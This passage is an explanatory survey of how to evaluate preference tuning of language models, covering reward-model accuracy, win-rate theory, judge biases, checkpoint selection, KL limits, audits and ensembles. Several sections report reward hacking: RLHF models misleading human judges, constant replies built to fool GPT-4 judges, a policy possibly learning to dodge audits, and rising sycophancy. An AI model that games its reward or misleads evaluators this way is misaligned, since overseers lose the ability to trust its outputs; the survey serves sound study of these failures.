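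They also call a mistake benign if the starting policy hardly ever writes the response. The theorem covers a fixed training time, and the probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so a rare error that is harmless in a short run may become harmful in a long one. This difference in training time is why the result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a response with a probability of 0.001 took over after tuning.

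On this basis, they propose a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as wrong whenever the dispreferred response gets the higher score. Harm-aware accuracy counts such a pair as wrong unless the dispreferred response scores below the policy's average. Suppose that average is 2. If the preferred response scores 0.5 and the dispreferred one 1, the pair counts as correct, because training will probably move the policy away from both. If the dispreferred response scores 2.5, the pair is wrong. A developer has to sample from the policy to estimate its average, but this takes little compute compared with a training run.

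To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and took the gold reward from another reward model. For each language model, they compared the reward models' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by the increase in gold reward.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted which reward models were better more reliably than ordinary accuracy did. The improvement is useful but does not solve the problem, because the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.4 about one time in eleven, so the case for the new measure depends on the similar pattern across language models, prompts and judges.

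Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. This is surprising because the reward model has to score the policy's own responses. However, the weights came from the policy before training, so they could not account for how training would change its responses.

### What a benchmark score is good for

A benchmark score is most useful for best-of-n with few samples, because the evidence covers many reward models and best-of-n uses the order of the scores much as the benchmark does. The score on the subset closest to the intended task is a better guide than the overall average. However, the 0.87 correlation applies to 16 samples, and errors that hardly matter there can dominate with hundreds of samples.

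The human votes collected for Preference Proxy Evaluations support using a benchmark score to choose the reward model that labels preference pairs for DPO. That evidence no longer applies directly if the policy then generates new responses for the same reward model to label, because the process becomes more like reinforcement learning.

For reinforcement learning, a benchmark score can rule out bad reward models. In the Tulu experiments, the three reward models that scored below 42 all gave worse results than the nine matched ones that scored about 50 or more. Above that level, a higher score was no reason to prefer one reward model to another. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. This means training a new one from the policy's base model, on prompts like those that PPO will use.

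Long runs need other evidence as well. Wen and colleagues' results suggest testing whether the reward model can tell excellent responses from decent ones, since an improving policy will write more of both. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) also reports evidence that pessimistic scores predict the trained model better than averages do. This makes sense if training pushes the policy toward the reward model's weakest area, which an average over six areas can hide. Short training runs with the intended policy are probably the only fair way to compare reward models that pass these checks, but they can miss a later collapse.

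## How far win rate itself tracks quality

Most of the experiments so far used win rate, or a similar score, as the outcome that easier-to-compute metrics should predict. A good argument supports this choice, but it takes the judge's preferences as given.

### The case for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath ask what form a language model's score must take if preference data are the only evidence of quality. They set two conditions. First, when there is only one prompt, and the model and its comparison model each give one fixed response, the score must rise whenever judges become more likely to prefer the model's response. Second, the score must weight everything by how often it occurs. If a system answers like model 1 in 30% of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures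 of prompts and of comparison models.

These conditions leave little choice. Any model is a mixture of simpler models that each give one fixed response, so by the second condition its score is an average over those cases. The first condition fixes what goes into the average, which gives

score = average of h(P(y beats y′)),

where the tuned model writes y, the comparison model writes y′, and h is any increasing function. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

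Ranking accuracy fails the second condition. Suppose model 1 gives the preferred response in a pair a probability of 0.03 and the dispreferred one 0.02, while model 2 gives them 0.01 and 0.015. Model 1 scores 100% on this pair and model 2 scores 0%, so a system that chooses between the two models by coin toss should score 50%. But its probabilities are the averages, 0.02 and 0.0175, so it scores 100%. Ranking accuracy also gives the pair the same weight no matter how rarely the system writes either response.

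The theorem allows a family of scores, which can rank the same two models differently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, average reward is also in this family, because it equals the average log-odds of winning plus a constant. Suppose model A beats the comparison model 60% of the time on each of two prompts, while model B wins 99% of the time on one and 15% on the other. A has the higher win rate (60% to 57%), but B has the higher average log-odds (1.43 to 0.41). Average reward and win rate can therefore move in opposite directions even if the reward model is perfect.

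The theorem also holds whatever the judges prefer. If they always pick the longer answer, the best model by this standard is the one that writes the longest answers. The theorem assumes that the developer knows the judges' preferences, but in practice the developer usually uses a language model to estimate them.

### The comparison model

Under the theorem, the developer chooses the comparison model, and that choice can reverse a result. Suppose one tuned model always writes responses with a reward of 2, while half of another's responses have a reward of 4 and half have a reward of −1. The table gives their Bradley-Terry win rates against a weak and a strong comparison model.

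| Reward of the comparison model's responses | Win rate of the steady model | Win rate of the uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 63% |
| 4 | 12% | 25% |

*Preference learning made easy* proves that, under Bradley-Terry, a single policy has the highest possible win rate against every comparison model. Real models fall short of that optimum, so their ranking by win rate can still depend on the comparison model.

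Circular preferences cause a worse problem, because the model with the higher win rate against a comparison model can lose to the other model directly. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Model 1 always writes A, model 2 always writes B, and the comparison model always writes C. Model 1 then beats the comparison model 30% of the time and model 2 beats it 70% of the time, but model 1 beats model 2 in 70% of direct comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences can't be circular, and any two of the three preference rates determine the third. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time.

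*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested for such effects with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Cycles between whole models were rare, but the sizes of some win rates were inconsistent with each other, especially between models of similar quality. Rankings differed substantially depending on which of 20 models served as the comparison model. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are usually close in quality, so they are probably among the harder models to compare reliably.

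Most developers compare every checkpoint with the reference model, which makes late changes look small. If the tuned model's reward equals the reference model's, a gain of 1 raises its win rate from 50% to 73%. If its reward is already 3 higher, the same gain raises its win rate only from 95% to 98%.

### Longer answers win more often

Both people and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, estimated how much this affected its ranking by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

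P(A beats B) = σ(gap in strength + w · gap in style).

The style terms covered length and formatting, such as headers and lists. Including them stops a model from getting credit for votes that its style explains. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives the weights from a later version that also included emotional tone. Length had a weight of 0.238, about eight times that of headers, the formatting feature with the next largest weight.

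AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a similar regression on the judge's verdicts. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were the same length as the comparison model's. Suppose a model's log-odds of winning are 0.8, and the regression attributes 0.6 of that to extra length. The raw win rate is then 69% and the corrected one is 55%.

The correction discounts useful detail along with padding, so an answer that wins because it includes a step the shorter answer left out loses credit it deserved. The effect of style also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) noticed that style affected votes on search questions differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to the uncorrected formula for search while it studied the difference (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

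Rafailov and colleagues looked at length from the training side. They took responses that DPO-tuned models had written to new prompts and fitted

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = γ · (length of y) + error

for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more when training kept the model close to its reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies more on simple features such as length. If so, length could account for part of a rise in win rate even early in tuning.

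However, implicit reward is summed over tokens, like KL divergence, so it would grow with length even if training had not favoured long answers. The regression therefore shows that implicit reward and length are correlated, but not that the model learned to prefer long answers.

### A constant reply that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how badly an automatic judge can fail. They entered "null models", which return the same text for every prompt, in three benchmarks judged by a 2023 version of GPT-4.

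| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A human judge would have given these replies a win rate of zero. Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval, so GPT-4 was not easy to fool in general. Zheng and colleagues designed the winning reply to mislead the judge, and it worked even though they developed it without the test prompts. Because the reply was short, the length correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, which made the error larger.

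A tuned model is unlikely to produce such a text by chance, but the result shows that a judge's reliability on ordinary responses guarantees little about its reliability on unusual ones. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* reports high agreement with human annotations and a ranking close to human rankings. Both claims can be true even if the judge prefers a constant reply to GPT-4's answers.

In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), Zheng asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to list the result, and they merged the request on October 23, 2024. The listing recorded the weakness but did not itself make the judge harder to fool. The benchmark's documentation, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval*, warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

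Leaderboards based on human votes have changed more visibly. In 2025, Arena strengthened its existing limits on repeated prompts, which filtered out about 10% of votes, and began discarding votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026, it corrected for two biases in votes from a new type of comparison. Voters favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

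Developers can also tune a model to win human votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in LMArena's ranking. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and LMArena tightened its rules. The model's rank fell when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment, so voters preferred it partly for how it wrote.

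*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that companies may overfit to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard without making better models. In one of its experiments, training on Chatbot Arena data produced a 112% gain. Arena objected that the gain was measured on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, and so could not support a claim about human votes. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but the gain is still a concern for developers who rely on automatic win rates. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Arena-Hard's prompts come from collections that include Chatbot Arena's own, so the training data closely resembled the test.

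### When people approve more wrong answers

Careful human judges would reject a constant reply, but they can still approve a wrong answer that looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024; a different Wen from the one who led the reward-model accuracy study) tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common, using two tasks with known answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test in the benchmark.

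They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the human judges mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which model had written them.

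| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than guessing. Carelessness does not explain the result for programs, because the students spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test that the judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58%, but it was easier to read, so its mistake was easier to find.

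In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious flaw that they found in the code for the story experiments. Training cut each story to a small fragment, and in 86% to 88% of cases the fragment lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not favour correct answers, which left little for the model to learn except persuasion.

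Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, and full stories for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The code for the programming experiment also truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

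Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that many training systems cut long texts and that real raters have no time to check long documents. This justifies hiding the story from the reward model better than it justifies hiding it from the model being trained. The people in the study did approve more wrong answers, but the story results come from training that could hardly reward correctness. The programming result is stronger evidence that ordinary RLHF can raise approval without improving the work.

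People can also accept wrong answers without any such training. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users judged answers from an AI that was right half the time. They accepted more answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers when the explanations were one-sided, and the smallest when they covered both merits and faults. A rater who reads only a confident argument for each response is therefore poorly equipped to judge it.

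### How often automatic judges agree with experts

Measurements from 2026 vary a lot with the task. *AskALCF* (2026) describes an automated diagnostic for a supercomputing help system that initially agreed with an expert reference on 108 of 150 conversation turns. Three accepted changes, out of twelve tested, raised this to 123. On the 52 turns held out from that process, agreement rose from 67% to 77%, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

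A judge can have a high agreement rate and still perform poorly on rare failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 automatic judges that flag problems in an educational AI product. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. After recalibration against human-reviewed cases, 49% were correct, and the judges still caught all the egregious failures in the test set.

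A judge's precision can change as tuning changes the mix of good and bad responses, even if the judge is no better or worse at recognizing each kind. For example, if a judge misjudges 5% of good responses and 5% of bad ones, and one response in 1,000 is bad, only 2% of the responses it flags as bad are actually bad. If one in ten is bad, 68% are.

Some apparent mistakes by judges are mistakes in the reference labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had people review 25 cases in which a judge seemed to have falsely reported a factual error. None was clearly a false report. In 22 cases the judge had found a different genuine error, two cases had faulty labels, and one was unclear.

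*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Models revised flawed responses with or without the user's feedback. Revisions made without feedback fixed the flaw less often, but a language-model judge consistently preferred them when the larger model wrote them. When the feedback came from real users, the judge also preferred the smaller model's revisions made without it. The preferred revisions may have been better in other ways, but a developer who followed the judge would have chosen the ones that more often left the user's complaint unresolved.

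### When tuning moves toward the judge's mistakes

Random mistakes by a judge do limited harm. If a judge reverses the right verdict 20% of the time, a true win rate of 70% appears as 62%, and better models still score higher. Mistakes concentrated in one kind of response are more harmful, because tuning can make that kind more common.

Suppose a tuned model sometimes writes polished but wrong responses. Experts would always prefer the comparison model's response to these, but the judge prefers the tuned model's 80% of the time. On all other responses, both the experts and the judge give the tuned model a win rate of 60%.

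| Share of polished but wrong responses | Win rate according to experts | Win rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% | 62% |
| 30% | 42% | 66% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% |

If the reference model writes such responses 1% of the time, a check on its output would barely reveal the weakness. In this example, the judged win rate keeps rising while the true one falls by half. In the DPO runs described earlier, GPT-4 win rates eventually fell, so the judge's ratings evidently reflected some of the damage, but true quality could have started falling sooner.

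Few studies have directly measured how a judge's errors change during tuning. Wen and Zhong's group did so for human judges, whose error rate rose in all three setups, though the story results come from flawed training. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that a large automatic judge of mathematics answers stayed accurate through a short tuning run. No one appears to have published how a judge's agreement with experts on open-ended responses changes as KL divergence from the reference model increases.

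Win rate should be most misleading when the judge shares the reward model's mistakes, because RLHF moves the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the judge and the reward model each misjudge 10% of ordinary responses. If their mistakes are independent, the judge will be wrong about 10% of the responses that the reward model misjudges. If they were trained on the same data and share most of their mistakes, the judge might be wrong about 80% of them. In both cases, the judge would be 90% accurate on a test of ordinary responses. The claim that shared mistakes make win rate less reliable is an inference from how training works, and the size of the overlap in real systems is largely unknown.

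A reward model and a judge can share mistakes that start with the people who label the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data can skew the reward and then the tuned model's behaviour. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model trained on their choices may do the same, and so may a judge trained on similar data. Such a judge would rate the tuned model higher as it became more flattering.

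Some studies deliberately use the same model to label the training pairs and to judge win rate. Zhang and Ranganath relabelled the pairs this way for the experiments in *Preference learning made easy*, much as Tang and colleagues had done at Google DeepMind. This allows a clean comparison of training methods, because each is trained on the preferences that the test measures. But the win rate can't show whether those preferences are faulty, however far the policy moves from the reference model.

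## Choosing checkpoints, distance limits and checks during training

Win rate on fresh responses is usually a better basis for choosing a DPO checkpoint than validation loss or pair accuracy, since both can keep improving while the model's own responses get worse. *Preference learning made easy* uses this mismatch to explain why stopping after one epoch, or choosing checkpoints by win rate, can work better than choosing them by loss.

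The case against loss is weaker for RLHF, which trains on scores of the model's own responses. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with PPO in 72 settings and found that a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate. Because the same judge supplied both the labels and the win rates, this result provides little evidence about what happens when the reward is wrong.

Win rate takes more work to measure than loss, but an automatic judge is now cheap. Wang, Du and colleagues paid $0.29 for 2,100 verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). Comparing ten checkpoints with the reference model on 500 prompts, in both orders, takes 10,000 verdicts, or about $1.40 at that price. By comparison, each of their training runs took four A100 GPUs for seven to nine hours.

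Noise is a bigger problem than cost. If ten equally good checkpoints are each tested on 500 prompts and the errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will be about 3.4 percentage points too high on average. A developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. The early checkpoints also need to be close together. In a pilot run by Wang and colleagues, the policy had moved more than 4 nats before the first measurement, so they repeated the run and measured every 10 steps.

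### How the Olmo 3 developers chose

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes how the developers selected checkpoints. For DPO, they tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, trained for one epoch each time, and compared the results on a suite of benchmarks. They then ran what they call a "vibe test", reading the best candidates' answers to a set of questions. They did not select by validation loss or pair accuracy.

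Varying the dataset size served as a form of early stopping. Scores on AlpacaEval and the logic test ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and beyond that more data either did not help or lowered them. Scores on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 had not levelled off by then, so no single stopping point was best for every skill.

For the Instruct models, which answer without a long reasoning trace, the developers also limited length by removing chat pairs whose two responses differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers in their vibe tests. The length-controlled model then improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and ended up stronger. The checkpoint that scores best at one stage is evidently not always the best starting point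 for the next, which is partly why the developers ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates.

The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Think model show how much the choice depends on the test.

| Stage | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFBench (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.1% | 66.2% | 37.0% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 70.7% | 34.4% |
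| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 74.2% | 72.5% | 47.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 69.1% | 78.1% | 68.1% |

The final model's AlpacaEval win rate was 9.5 points lower than the DPO model's, but it was much better at mathematics and instruction following. That is probably a good trade for a reasoning model but a poor one for a chat assistant. Anyone choosing by AlpacaEval alone would have kept the DPO model, whatever the intended use. Win rate is a good guide only if the benchmark's prompts resemble that use.

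Training reward would have been misleading too. When the developers trained on one domain at a time, the model earned more reward in that domain than with mixed training, but it did no better on the benchmarks. Training only on precise instructions raised scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, but AlpacaEval scores fell.

### What each kind of limit controls

A KL penalty sets a price on distance from the reference model. How far the policy then moves depends on how much reward it can gain by moving. If the reward model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy raises the average score by s²/β and ends up at a KL divergence of

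s² / (2β²).

With s = 1 and β = 0.5, that is 2 nats. If another reward model ranks every response the same way but gives scores with twice the spread, the same β allows 8 nats. A fixed limit of 2 nats would apply in both cases.

Each β corresponds to some budget, but the developer learns its size only after training. Training also often stops short of the optimal policy. In Zhang and Ranganath's RLHF runs on HH-RLHF, win rate was 70% at β = 0.001, 64% at 0.01, 69% at 0.1 and 55% at 1. The dip at 0.01 is much larger than the sampling error, so it probably comes from the training process. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running several random seeds.

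A penalty can also let a policy move very far from its reference model. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main runs. After 600 steps, the Qwen policies were on average 112 or 119 nats from their reference model, depending on the reward model, and the Llama policies were 179 or 261 nats away. These distances were measured from a fixed starting model. Lambert notes that some developers instead use an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint as the reference, in which case the reported KL can be small even when the policy has moved far from the starting model.

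Early stopping limits the amount of training, so how far the model moves from its reference depends on the learning rate, the model and the data. It is often the main safeguard in DPO, although a developer can also estimate the KL at each checkpoint. None of these limits shows where quality peaks, and the rule that ties the budget to the amount of preference data is still untested.

### When staying close does not help

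Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that staying close to the reference model is only useful if that model is already fairly good. They accept that a KL penalty can produce a strong language model despite a flawed reward, given a "sufficiently performant reference policy", but they study tasks without one.

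If the quality of the reference model's responses is normally distributed, the distance limit from earlier implies that raising the average by one standard deviation takes at least 0.5 nats, and raising it by four takes at least 8. If the average response is four standard deviations below acceptable quality, a policy with a budget of 2 nats can close at most half of that gap, even with a perfect reward model.

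Many recent training recipes drop the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* removes it from reinforcement learning to allow larger changes to the policy, and reports no overoptimization or instability as a result. It describes removing the penalty as common practice. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance without the penalty.

Most of the Olmo 3 reward came from checks that are hard to exploit. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution, ran code against tests, and checked whether a response followed each instruction. Only the general chat prompts relied on a language-model judge. The training algorithm also clips each update, which discourages sudden changes but does not limit the total distance from the reference model. Dropping the penalty on that distance is riskier when a learned reward model supplies the whole reward, because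 the policy then has many more errors to exploit.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that a penalty tied to a fixed model can limit progress, but calls removing it "often unwise" because language models have an enormous range of possible outputs and get sparse rewards.

There is less direct evidence on how much the penalty protects quality. In Wang and colleagues' runs, gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which they credit to the penalty. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger ones. But these comparisons used one seed each, and the fall at the standard setting ranged from 0 to 0.10.

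### Auditing a share of the training responses

Scoring every training response with a large, trusted model may be too expensive, but a developer can score some of them. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a proxy reward model built on the same base. They used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward and put all scores on a common scale.

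Most responses earned the proxy reward as usual. With probability p, a response was audited and earned

gold − F · max(0, proxy − gold − τ).

An audited response received its gold reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a tolerance τ. The penalty was F times the amount beyond τ. Suppose the proxy gives a response 2.0, the gold model gives it 0.5, and τ is 1. Without an audit, the response receives 2.0. With an audit, it receives −2.0 if F = 5 and −24.5 if F = 50.

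The researchers kept p · F at 1, so fines were larger when audits were rarer. They also tried a targeted version, which audited a response when the proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. Each run produced 307,200 responses. Two Gemma 4 judges that were not used in training then compared the final model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's.

| Training | Share audited | F | Win rate | Final gold reward | Share of proxy gain not matched by gold |
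|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 1.67 | 41% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 1.73 | 37% |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 1.72 | 20% |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 1.71 | 21% |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 1.90 | 11% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 1.67 | 5% |
| Gold reward throughout | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | 2.24 | −26% |

Frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Randomly auditing 5% of responses closed nearly half the gap in win rate between no audits and full gold reward. Rare audits with severe penalties probably did worse partly because a few extreme penalties dominated each update.

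The gap between proxy and gold reward can shrink without responses getting much better. Auditing 2% of responses and penalizing overrated ones halved the share of the proxy reward gain that gold reward didn't match, but gold reward rose by only 0.05 and win rate by 0.6 points. Most of the change came from a smaller rise in proxy reward, because the penalties taught the model to avoid overrated responses.

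Targeted audits gave the highest win rate among the partial audits, but per audit they were no more effective than random ones. The researchers set the rule to audit 5% of responses, but the rate rose to 8.2% because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. There was also a slight excess of responses just below the audit threshold, which could mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

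Gold reward stops being an independent check once it is used in training, so the researchers switched to separate judges. A developer can keep the check independent by using gold-reward audits only for monitoring. In the same experiments, the gold models scored 10% of training responses, about 512 every ten steps, without affecting the reward. If the responses are independent, that is enough to measure average gold reward to within roughly 0.09 standard deviations.

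An average can still miss a serious change in behaviour. The researchers questioned the models on 300 invented laws, books, towns and other things. The Qwen model made up details in 83% of cases before reinforcement learning and 97% after training against the Qwen proxy. Training against a Llama proxy instead raised the share of ordinary factual questions that the model left unanswered from 10% to 67%. Gold reward did not reveal either change, because the training prompts rarely included such questions.

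Sycophancy is also worth testing separately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Running a fixed set of questions that test for sycophancy at every checkpoint takes little compute and can reveal changes that a general win rate would not show.

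### What an ensemble can and cannot catch

An older defence is to score each response with several reward models. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested cautious ways to combine the scores, such as using the lowest one or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. That year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training, but that the members can still share mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, summarize that result and work out why it limits what an ensemble can do.

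Suppose each member's error is c + u, where c is common to all members and u is the member's own. With J members, the error of their average score has variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Adding members shrinks only the second part. Disagreement between members also reflects only u, because c cancels when one member's score is subtracted from another's. The table assumes that each member's error has a variance of 1. Its last column gives Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the average amount by which the ensemble overrates the best of 256 responses.

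| Members | Correlation between their errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Largest average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | – | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.2 |

When the correlation between ensemble members is 0.5, going from 5 members to 20 hardly helps. At 0.9, the ensemble is barely better than one model, even though the members' close agreement looks reassuring.

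Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that the whole ensemble shares. If every member adds a point to any answer with a bulleted list, the scores look exactly as they would if lists made answers one point better. The developer therefore needs an outside check of quality. Random errors in that check look like errors shared by the whole ensemble, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two different kinds of check, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

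Ensemble members may share errors most often where those errors do the most harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all members may make similar mistakes on responses unlike their training data, and tuning moves the policy toward such responses.

Later experiments give mixed results. In Wolf and colleagues' repeated training rounds, averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score gave substantially better results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the lower of two proxies' scores gave a win rate of 61.4%, against 66.6% for a single proxy. They conclude that the ensemble made the model worse, but the model trained with the ensemble had a higher gold reward (1.78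 against 1.67), which was not used to train either model. Because the two measures disagree and there were only two seeds, the result is more a warning about this pair of proxies than about ensembles in general.

### Refreshing the reward model

New human labels on the current model's responses can reveal mistakes that every existing reward model shares. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that early RLHF projects collected such labels because their first reward models, trained on the starting model's mostly low-scoring responses, became unreliable at high scores. Collecting the labels and retraining was effective but slow and expensive.

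When Wolf and colleagues simulated this process, pooling the labels from every round helped most between 50 and 200 nats from the reference model. Training only on the newest labels also prevented the first round's collapse but worked less well. Old labels evidently remain useful after the policy has moved on, although training on all of them takes longer each round.

A refreshed reward model stays reliable only for a limited distance. The gap between average proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but within each round the two rewards diverged again once the policy moved far enough from the responses in the newest labels. It is also better to refresh before a collapse, since overoptimized policies in these experiments rarely recovered.

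Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method that uses new labels more efficiently by keeping the existing reward and learning a correction to it. In each round, people compare the newly trained policy's behaviour with the reference policy's. If the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method lowers the score of the worse behaviour where possible and leaves the better one's unchanged, because reward hacking usually starts with a behaviour whose score is too high. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but it was tested on simulated control tasks, so its value for language models is unknown.

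Reweighting old comparisons takes less work than collecting new labels, but only new labels can cover new kinds of response. Even when a language model does the labelling, the reward model still has to be retrained and maintained. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, suggest using a scorer that needs little compute first and a more compute-intensive one only where needed.

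### One run judged by five numbers

Here is an invented RLHF run with five checkpoints. Audited quality is the average gold score of 400 fresh responses and is not used in training. Audited quality and proxy reward both start at zero and use the same scale.

| Checkpoint | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Ranking accuracy | Win rate | Audited quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 nats | 0.00 | 52% | 50% | 0.00 |
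| A | 4 nats | 0.50 | 54% | 60% | 0.42 |
| B | 12 nats | 0.90 | 56% | 66% | 0.64 |
| C | 30 nats | 1.30 | 57% | 69% | 0.62 |
| D | 60 nats | 1.70 | 58% | 72% | 0.42 |
| E | 110 nats | 2.00 | 59% | 67% | 0.15 |

Different rules would select four different checkpoints.

| Rule | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | E | Training keeps raising this score, including through the reward model's mistakes |
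| Highest ranking accuracy | E | The fixed pairs do not include what the model now writes |
| Highest win rate | D | The judge likes a style that the audit marks down |
| Farthest checkpoint within 5 nats | A | The budget ends training while quality is still rising |
| Highest audited quality | B | Later gains in proxy reward bring no further improvement |

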